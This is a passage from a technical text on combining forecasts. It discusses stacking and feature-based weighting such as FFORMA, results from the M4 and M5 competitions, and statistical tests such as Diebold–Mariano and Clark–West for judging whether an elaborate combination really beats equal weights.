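Fitting the weights on in-sample forecasts gives too much weight to the models that overfit most. For example, suppose two regressions are fitted to the same 40 months of demand data, in which the noise has a variance of 9. Model A has two coefficients and captures everything predictable. Model B has the same two plus 18 worthless ones.

| Model | Coefficients | Expected in-sample MSE | Expected MSE on new months |
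|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8.55 | 9.45 |
| B | 20 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The last column assumes that the predictors take similar values in the new months. If the retailer regresses past demand on the two sets of in-sample forecasts, B gets a weight of exactly 1 and A gets 0, whatever the data, because B's fit is already as close to past demand as any combination of the 20 predictors can be, and A uses only two of them. The best weights on new months are 1 for A and 0 for B. Using held-out forecasts in the regression avoids this problem because B's worthless coefficients make its held-out forecasts worse.

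However, holding out data does not reduce estimation error. Breiman stacked very similar models, such as decision trees of different sizes, and unrestricted least squares gave unstable weights that predicted poorly on new data. Breiman therefore required the weights to be non-negative, which acts as a form of shrinkage.

### Letting the weights vary

A linear combiner gives each model the same weight in every situation. A nonlinear one can let the weights depend on features **z** of the series or of current conditions:

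$$\hat y=\sum_i w_i(\mathbf z)\,f_i$$

For example, a decision tree could put most of the weight on one model for strongly seasonal products and on another for the rest. The weights can also depend on something as simple as the date. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) sets each weight to 1/m plus a smooth function of time, so shrinking that function to zero gives the equal-weight average.

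Other nonlinear combiners produce the combined forecast directly from the component forecasts, without combination weights. This lets them capture almost any pattern, but it also introduces new kinds of error. For example, a regression tree predicts averages of past outcomes, so if demand has never been above 122, the tree cannot forecast 150 even when every component forecast is 150, whereas a weighted average would.

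The best-known method that learns weights from features is FFORMA, short for feature-based forecast model averaging, which Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, developed for the M4 competition. Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, explains how it works. The method holds back the end of every series, fits nine standard forecasting methods to the rest and records their errors. It also calculates 42 features of each series, including its length and the strength of its trend and seasonality. Boosted trees, which are sums of many decision trees fitted one after another, then turn the features into a score sᵢ for each forecasting method. The weights are

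$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

They are always positive and sum to one, which limits overfitting.

The trees minimise the weighted average of the nine methods' own errors, Σwᵢ × errorᵢ, and not the error of the combined forecast. These can be very different. Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, use a formula that connects them when the errors are squared and the weights sum to one:

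$$\text{MSE}_{\text{combined}}=\sum_i w_i\,\text{MSE}_i-\sum_{i<j}w_iw_jD_{ij}$$

Here Dᵢⱼ is the average squared difference between forecasts i and j. The retailer's forecasts A and B each have an MSE of 6, and their average squared difference is 12. Equal weights therefore give an MSE of 6 − ¼ × 12 = 3, as in the first example. A squared-error version of FFORMA's objective would omit the second term, so every choice of weights would score 6, even putting all the weight on A. FFORMA thus learns which methods tend to be accurate for a given kind of series but, like inverse-MSE weights, does not account for which errors cancel.

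Kang and colleagues replaced the 42 features with measures of how far apart the component forecasts are. This adds information about diversity to the inputs, but the objective still omits it.

### Learning from many series at once

The shortest yearly series in the M4 competition have 13 observations, and the competition required six years of forecasts. Holding back the last six years of such a series provides only six outcomes, too few to fit nine weights for that series alone. Fitting one shared set of weights to all 23,000 yearly series provides 138,000 held-out outcomes, or more than 15,000 per weight.

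Sharing weights across series loses some accuracy because the best weights differ from series to series. Suppose, as in the earlier example of drifting weights, that the optimal combination of two forecasts has an MSE of 75 and the difference between the forecasts has a variance of 100. Each series has 24 held-out months, and the optimal weight on the first forecast has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across series. The feature-based model has 50 coefficients and explains half the variance of the optimal weights. The table gives the approximate expected loss relative to the optimal weights.

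| Weights | Loss with 20 series | Loss with 1,000 series |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fitted separately for each series | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| One fitted weight shared by all series | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Fitted function of features | 8.3 | 0.7 |

The feature-based model is by far the worst choice with 20 series and the best with 1,000. Sharing one weight across all series beats fitting a separate weight to each if the optimal weights vary less across series than a separately fitted weight would vary by chance. These figures assume the series are independent, so a recession that hit all of them at once would reduce the benefit of sharing.

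### The M4 competition

The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, covered 100,000 series. Comb, the organisers' main benchmark, was the equal-weight average of three exponential smoothing methods. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far Reaching Contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical models. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb.

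*A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) lists the gains over Comb on the competition's overall score, which averages two scaled measures of absolute error. The winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network by Slawek Smyl of Uber, improved on Comb by 8.6%. FFORMA came second with 6.7%. The sixth-placed entry improved on Comb by 5.6% without fitting any combination weights. *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes it as the median of four automatic statistical models. FFORMA's error was therefore only about 1.2% lower than the median's.

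Kang and colleagues' comparison looks far more favourable to learned weights. They gave FFORMA and the equal-weight average the same eight component methods and measured the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), which divides the average absolute forecast error by the average absolute past change in the series, taken year-on-year when the data are seasonal. FFORMA's MASE was 1.559, 18% lower than the equal-weight average's 1.904. About a third of this gain came from daily series, which make up 4% of the data.

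The two results are compatible, given the quality of the components. Three of Kang and colleagues' eight methods are crude: one repeats the last value, one repeats the value from a year earlier, and one extends the average past change. Together they receive three eighths of the weight in the equal-weight average. The next table compares several methods on the same scale, using only the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which are 95% of the total. Its figures are calculated from the results of Kang and colleagues, of Petropoulos and Svetunkov, and of *FFORMPP* (2019), a study that predicts each model's error from the features of a series.

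| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Equal-weight average of eight methods | 1.70 |
| Single model with the lowest predicted error for each series | 1.64 |
| Exponential smoothing alone | 1.60 |
| Median of the same four models for every series | 1.49 |
| FFORMA weights on the eight methods | 1.48 |
| Median of the four models with the lowest predicted errors for each series | 1.48 |
| FFORMA as submitted, with nine methods | 1.47 |
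| Winning hybrid | 1.45 |

The equal-weight average of eight forecasts was worse than one of its own members. FFORMA's error was 0.22 lower than that average's, but the median of four good models was 0.21 lower without any fitted weights. Petropoulos and Svetunkov chose the four models before the competition, so they did not benefit from hindsight. Using the median mattered little, since the equal-weight average of the same four models had practically the same MASE. Learning the weights was a good way to handle poor components, but choosing better components worked nearly as well.

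The number of series matters too. Kang and colleagues repeated their test on 955 series of monthly sales from a North American food manufacturer, one for each combination of product and country. FFORMA's MASE was 0.960, slightly worse than the equal-weight average's 0.956. Weights based on the differences between forecasts scored 0.937, only 2% better than the equal-weight average.

Later attempts to improve on FFORMA often changed both the components and the combiner. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (Ankile and Krange, 2022) beat FFORMA with automatically generated features and a more diverse set of models, so the improvement cannot be credited to the combiner alone. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) included the type of hybrid that won M4 among the component models. In that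 study, FFORMA was the best combiner on average, and averaging was more robust than stacking.

In the 2020 M5 competition to forecast Walmart sales, the winner averaged boosted-tree models with equal weights. The organisers reported that its error was about 22% lower than that of their best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. None of this gain came from estimating combination weights.

### Stacking on fifty datasets

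Bosch and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether nonlinear combiners are better, because they gave every combiner the same component forecasts. They used 50 datasets with about 90,000 series and 11 component models, ranging from exponential smoothing to neural networks. One was Chronos-Bolt, a *foundation model*, which is a network pretrained on a large and varied collection of series. The baseline was the median of the 11 forecasts. The table shows the average error relative to this baseline for point forecasts and for *quantile* forecasts, which give the levels that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities. For the last column, they removed the five best models and recalculated the median from the other six.

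| Combiner | Point forecasts | Quantile forecasts | Quantile forecasts, six weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model chosen on held-out data | 1.026 | 1.001 | 1.058 |
| Weights based on each model's past error | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.994 |
| Greedy selection | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.990 |
| Fitted linear weights | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.978 |
| Nonlinear combiner | 1.033 | 1.011 | 1.002 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

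Greedy selection builds an equal-weight average one model at a time, adding the model that lowers the held-out error most. It can add the same model more than once, which gives that model a larger share of the final average.

For point forecasts, fitted linear weights lowered the error by 2.5% compared with the median, while the nonlinear combiner raised it by 3.3%. The nonlinear combiner in the table is a set of boosted trees that takes the rescaled component forecasts as inputs. Bosch and colleagues chose the representative of each category by its average rank on the test data, from 18 linear combiners but only four nonlinear ones. This favours the linear category somewhat, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of almost 6%.

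The best of the 18 linear combiners for point forecasts was one of the simplest. It fits one weight per model, shared by all the series in a dataset, and requires the weights to be positive and sum to one. It closely resembles constrained least-squares combination, but minimises scaled absolute errors instead of squared errors. More flexible versions, with separate weights for each series or each step ahead, ranked lower.

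The forecast combination puzzle comes mostly from short records. Bosch and colleagues present their results as a challenge to it, but their records were long. With five held-out windows, their smallest dataset has 87 held-out values per weight and their largest about 265,000, compared with five per weight in the US GNP study. Neighbouring hours and related series are strongly correlated, but estimation error should still be small in most of these datasets. A gain of only 2.5% under such good conditions suggests that the optimal shared weights were not much better than the median.

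*Multi-layer stacking* had the lowest error in every column. It trains 14 combiners, some linear and some not, on the earlier held-out windows, uses greedy selection on the last window to choose weights for averaging them, and then refits the 14 on all the windows. For point forecasts its error was 2.2% lower than that of the fitted linear weights, but the median training time rose from 5 seconds to 443. It tended to do worse on the 11 datasets where the combiners differed most in accuracy, perhaps because one window was too little data to tell which were more accurate.

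This success makes the nonlinear combiners more useful than their average results suggest. With the six weaker models, the nonlinear combiner had the lowest error of all the methods on eight datasets and the linear one on only two, even though the linear one was better on average. Boosted trees sometimes find a real pattern and sometimes fit noise, and averaging them with safer methods keeps part of the gain from the pattern while limiting the error from the noise.

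The choice of components again made a large difference. With all 11 models, picking the one with the best held-out record matched the median on quantile forecasts. Without the five best models, which included Chronos-Bolt, picking a single model this way was 5.8% worse than the median. Only one of the 11 was a foundation model, so the test is little help in deciding how to weight several foundation models, which may make similar errors if their training data overlap.

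A neural combiner has even less data to learn from when it is trained on a single series. Adeli Sadabad and colleagues trained one to predict Nordic electricity prices from the component forecasts. It did not improve on constrained least squares or on weights inversely proportional to each model's RMSE, and it beat the equal-weight average only marginally.

### A network trained on simulated mixtures

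*The Simulacrum* (Montero-Manso and Scharth, 2026) avoids the shortage of training series by simulating them. Each simulated series is a mixture of an exponential smoothing process and an ARIMA process, with a random mixing weight between 0 and 1. The same random shocks drive both processes, because in practice two models of one series are subject to the same shocks. A neural network learns to estimate the mixing weight and forecast the next values from the mixed series alone. It then forecasts real series without further training.

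The supply of simulated series is unlimited, so the network can come close to the best possible rule for such mixtures. But each real series has only 30 or 40 observations, which limits how accurately even the best rule can estimate the weight.

On M4's yearly series, most of the improvement over ordinary exponential smoothing came from estimating that model more accurately rather than from combining models. Ordinary exponential smoothing has a MASE of 3.44 in the *FFORMPP* results. A network that Montero-Manso and Scharth trained only on simulated exponential smoothing series scored 3.09, 10% lower. The network trained on mixtures scored 3.01, a further 2.6% lower and slightly better than FFORMA's 3.06. On quarterly series all the gains were small, with scores of 1.16, 1.15 and 1.13.

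Even the last step owes little to learned weights. Montero-Manso and Scharth also took the equal-weight average of the two single-process networks and counted how often the mixture network had a lower error:

| Series | Share on which the mixture network beat equal weights |
|---|---|
| M4, yearly | 50.7% |
| M4, quarterly | 50.3% |
| Tourism, yearly | 59.1% |
| Tourism, quarterly | 52.9% |
| M1, yearly | 48.2% |
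| M1, quarterly | 54.9% |

A network trained to combine these two types of model beat equal weights on barely more than half of the 47,000 yearly and quarterly M4 series. A method with this win rate could still have a lower average error if its wins were larger than its losses.

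## Testing whether a more elaborate method beats the baseline

The mixture network beat equal weights on 50.7% of M4's 23,000 yearly series. That would be about two standard errors above one half if the series were independent, but many cover the same years and recessions. Most gains over a good simple combination are small, often below 5%, so a careless comparison can easily show a false gain or hide a real one.

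### Setting up the comparison

A forecaster who wants a fair test can follow four steps:

1. Choose the baselines before seeing any results.
2. Replay history, fitting the weights for each test period only on data that existed when the forecast was due.
3. Choose every penalty, window length and number of components inside the training record.
4. Score all methods on the same periods, and keep each method's error for every period as well as the totals.

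Several baselines are necessary because an elaborate method can win for uninteresting reasons.

| Baseline | Fitted coefficients | What a win over it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast on the training record | 0 | Combining was worthwhile |
| Equal-weight average | 0 | Something in the method helped, perhaps only a bias correction |
| Bias-corrected average | 1 | The gain is more than a shift in level |
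| Least squares without an intercept | m | The gain is more than unequal weights |
| Least squares with an intercept | m + 1 | The extra machinery itself was useful |

The second step has to include the delay before outcomes are known. Suppose the retailer forecasts three months ahead and receives each month's sales figure one month late. At the end of June it forecasts September, but its latest known outcome is May's, so the most recent error it can use is from four months before the target month. DelSole and Tippett, in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, apply the same rule to a regression that predicts Pacific temperatures, where a forecast issued at the start of November uses October's observation. Revised data need similar care. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares each model's errors on the data available at the time with its errors on revised data, to test whether the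 revisions alone change its accuracy.

For the third step, the forecaster replays history inside each training record too, choosing the penalty that does best on its later part.

Scoring every method on the same periods matters because forecasts tend to be wrong about the same events. If one method has no forecast for a recession quarter, that quarter has to be excluded from every method's score.

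### The Diebold–Mariano test

Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, warn that ranking combinations by MSE without a statistical test can give inconsistent results. The usual test is the one Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. It starts from the difference in squared errors in each test period:

$$d_t = e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2$$

If method 2 is better, these differences are positive on average. With n test periods, the test statistic is their mean divided by its standard error:

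$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

Here γ̂₀ is the variance of the differences and γ̂ₖ is their covariance with the differences k periods earlier. A test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level in a large sample. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) attribute the test's quick success to its simplicity and the wide range of error measures it can handle.

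The covariance terms allow for serial correlation. Forecasts made h periods ahead overlap, so even good ones have errors that are correlated over h − 1 periods. Many studies therefore set K to h − 1, but this can be too low. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes positive autocorrelation in the differences as typical of macroeconomic studies. This autocorrelation makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

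Serial correlation makes a large difference to the test on the airline forecasts for 1953. For the equal-weight average against Box–Jenkins, the better single forecast, the mean difference is 37.7 and γ̂₀ is 3,409. Ignoring serial correlation gives a statistic of 2.24, which looks significant. But the differences have an autocorrelation of 0.54, and adding one covariance term, with γ̂₁ = 1,825, lowers the statistic to 1.55.

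Twelve months are also too few for the large-sample threshold. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) notes that the standard test can reject at the wrong rate in finite samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies this correction and takes the threshold from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the airline data, the correction multiplies the statistic by 0.96 and the t distribution raises the threshold to 2.20, so even the statistic of 2.24 falls below the threshold.

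For forecasts several steps ahead, the estimated variance in the denominator can be negative, which leaves no usable statistic. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens often at realistic sample sizes. One solution is to multiply each γ̂ₖ by 1 − k/(K + 1), which prevents negative estimates. With K = 1, the airline statistic becomes 1.81.

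### When one method contains the other

Least squares contains the equal-weight average as a special case, so when equal weights are optimal, estimation error alone gives the fitted combination a higher expected MSE on new data. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this by subtracting the average squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger method's MSE. In each period they calculate

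$$f_t = e_{1t}^2-\left[e_{2t}^2-(\hat y_{1t}-\hat y_{2t})^2\right]$$

where method 1 is the simpler one. They then divide the mean of fₜ by its standard error and reject equality at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because the alternative is that the larger method is better.

In 48 sets of simulations, a test meant to reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time rejected it about 8% of the time with the adjustment. Without the adjustment, the median rejection rate was below 1%.

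The adjusted test measures something different from the raw comparison, though. Suppose four forecasts have 60 quarters of training data, and the equal-weight average has an MSE 2% above the optimal V\*. Fitting the weights instead gives an MSE about 5% above V\*, so the fitted combination's MSE is higher than the average's by 3% of V\*. The average squared gap between the two combined forecasts is 2% + 5% = 7% of V\*. Clark and West's adjusted difference therefore favours the fitted combination by 7% − 3% = 4% of V\*.

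A significant Clark–West result can correctly indicate that the optimal weights are unequal, but it is not enough to decide which forecast to use. That decision should rest on the raw difference in MSE, and a forecaster with 60 quarters of data should still use the average.

If the fitted weights are almost equal, the weighted forecast is nearly the same as the simple average, and both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold–Mariano ratio shrink towards zero. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to both so that the test remains valid.

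### How many periods it takes to detect a 3% gain

Assume that both methods have unbiased, normally distributed errors that are independent over time, with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of r between the two methods' errors. The variance of the squared-error difference is then

$$\operatorname{var}(d)=2\sigma_1^4+2\sigma_2^4-4r^2\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2$$

To have an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the forecaster needs about

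$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\operatorname{var}(d)}{(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)^2}$$

| Correlation between the two methods' errors | Test periods for a 3% lower MSE | Test periods for a 10% lower MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34,000 | 2,800 |
| 0.9 | 6,400 | 550 |
| 0.95 | 3,300 | 290 |
| 0.985 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 690 | 70 |

A slight advantage is easier to detect when the two forecasts' errors, e₁ and e₂, are highly correlated. The difference in squared errors equals (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ + e₂), and a shock that hits both forecasts cancels in the first factor. When the errors are nearly the same, the difference is therefore small in every period.

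The size of the optimal combination's gain over the equal-weight average determines the correlation between their errors. The optimal combination's error has the same covariance with every component error, so a 3% gain implies a correlation of √0.97, or 0.985. Detecting that gain takes about 1,000 test periods, which is less than three years of daily data but 250 years of quarterly data.

Fitted weights need a longer test. If the average's MSE is 6% above V\* and fitting adds 3%, the net gain is still about 3%, but the extra noise makes the two forecasts less alike, so the test needs about 3,200 periods. If the differences also have an autocorrelation of 0.3 that fades geometrically, the required number rises by a factor of 1.3/0.7, or almost 1.9. Frazier and colleagues likewise find that the smallest difference between two sets of weights that a test can detect depends on the loss function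 and on how variable the component forecasts are.

*Statistically significant forecasting improvements* (Ashley, 2003) uses simulations to estimate how large an observed advantage must be to be significant at the 5% level. With 160 test periods and independent errors, one method's error variance had to be 29% higher than the other's. A correlation of 0.9 between the two methods' errors lowered this to 12%. If each method's errors also had an autocorrelation of 0.9, the requirement rose to 40%. In one example, a model of US share prices had an MSE 8% lower than that of a constant-growth forecast over 96 quarters, and the Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.22.

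If a short test finds no significant difference in accuracy, the equal-weight average is still the sensible default because it is simpler. The result doesn't show that the average is as accurate as the more elaborate method.

### Seasonal climate forecasts around the globe

DelSole, Yang and Tippett (2012), in *Is unequal weighting significantly better than equal weighting for multi‐model forecasting?*, tested whether any unequal weights would give significantly smaller errors than equal ones. Their test doesn't require choosing a weighting method first. They applied it to retrospective seasonal forecasts of temperature and precipitation from five models that simulate the atmosphere and ocean together.

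Unequal weights had a statistically significant advantage over equal weights across about 25% of the globe for temperature and 10% of the land for precipitation.

At a 5% significance level, about 5% of places would show an advantage by chance even if equal weights were optimal everywhere, so the share for precipitation is only about twice the chance rate. But seasonal records are short, so the test could easily have missed small, real advantages. Equal weights here also include a weight of zero on every model, which amounts to forecasting the long-run average. Places where no model has any skill therefore count in favour of equal weights, although the equal-weight average would be a poor forecast there.

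### Common faults and their signs

A forecaster can make a bias correction look good by estimating it on the test data. The sign of this fault is a corrected forecast whose average test error is exactly zero. Cross-validation avoids that but can still mislead when errors persist, because the months on either side of the missing one carry much of the same error. The airline average illustrates both problems:

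| Months used to estimate the bias | MSE with correction | MSE without correction |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve, including the month being forecast | 138 | 150 |
| The other eleven | 164 | 150 |
| The others, leaving out the neighbouring months too | 209 | 150 |
| Earlier months only, tested on February to December | 189 | 164 |

If the errors were independent, leaving out the neighbouring months would have raised the MSE only from 164 to about 167, because the bias would be estimated from slightly fewer months. The much larger increase here is a sign that the errors are dependent.

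Leave-one-out can also make regression look worse than it is. If one of 21 years is 2 degrees warmer than average, the mean of the other 20 is 0.1 degrees lower than the mean of all 21. A regression without real skill forecasts close to that mean, so its forecasts tend to be lower for warm years and higher for cold ones. Chen and van den Dool, in *Combination of Multimodel Probabilistic Forecasts Using an Optimal Weighting System*, reduce this effect by leaving out two more years chosen at random, as in the Pacific temperature study. But randomly chosen years are rarely neighbours, so this does little about persistence.

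DelSole and Tippett estimated each climate model's bias on data from 1982–1998 and compared the models on data from 1999 onwards. One US model did worse than all the others within a few years, because new satellite data had changed its behaviour around 1999. A correction estimated over the whole period would have partly hidden this.

Choosing the best method after seeing the scores is harder to spot. If ten methods are no better than the baseline and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes a one-sided 5% test is 40%. One sign of this problem is that the chosen method never scores worse than the baseline. At each place, Chen and van den Dool chose between equal, skill-based and ridge weights by their cross-validated score, then used the same cross-validated forecasts to measure the improvement. Because equal weights were one of the options, the chosen weights could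 not score worse than them, and the average gains in correlation of 0.02 to 0.05 are probably too high.

Trying many training windows can cause the same fault. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, propose tests that cover a range of window sizes. For a few methods that all contain the baseline as a special case, Hubrich and West, in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, adjust the MSEs as Clark and West do and test all the methods at once, for example with the largest of their t-statistics. A simpler safeguard is to choose the winner on one period and report its score on a later one.

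A baseline is too weak if an even simpler forecast beats it. DelSole and Tippett regressed a Pacific temperature index on its own value a few months earlier, with a separate slope and intercept for each calendar month. From 1999 to 2014, this regression was closer to the outcome significantly more often than the equal-weight multimodel average and all but two of the climate models. A more elaborate combination could therefore have beaten the equal-weight average and still been worse than the regression. In a shorter comparison from 2011 to 2014, the regression clearly beat only one model.

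A few extreme periods can decide the result. Ashley describes two models of US wheat consumption. Over 16 quarters, one had a 19% lower MSE than the other, with a p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. Without one outlying quarter, the gain was 15% and the median p-value was 0.08. An outlier can also hide a difference. In the leave-one-out comparison of the airline forecasts, equal weights beat fitted weights with a test statistic of 1.5. Removing July cuts the average gap by two thirds but raises the statistic to 2.8, because July also accounted for most of the variance.

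Rare events are an extreme case. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) studies forecasts of ranges that outcomes should rarely fall outside. When very few misses are expected in the test period, no valid test has much power, yet the Diebold–Mariano test almost always rejects, whichever forecast is better.

Such periods show up as sudden jumps in a plot of the running total of dₜ. DelSole and Tippett instead plot a count that rises by one when the first forecast is closer and falls by one when the second is, so no single period can dominate. With 40 independent periods, one forecast must be closer in at least 27 to be significantly better at the 5% level. But the count ignores the size of the errors, so a method that is slightly closer in 27 periods and much less accurate in the other 13 can pass this test despite having the larger MSE.
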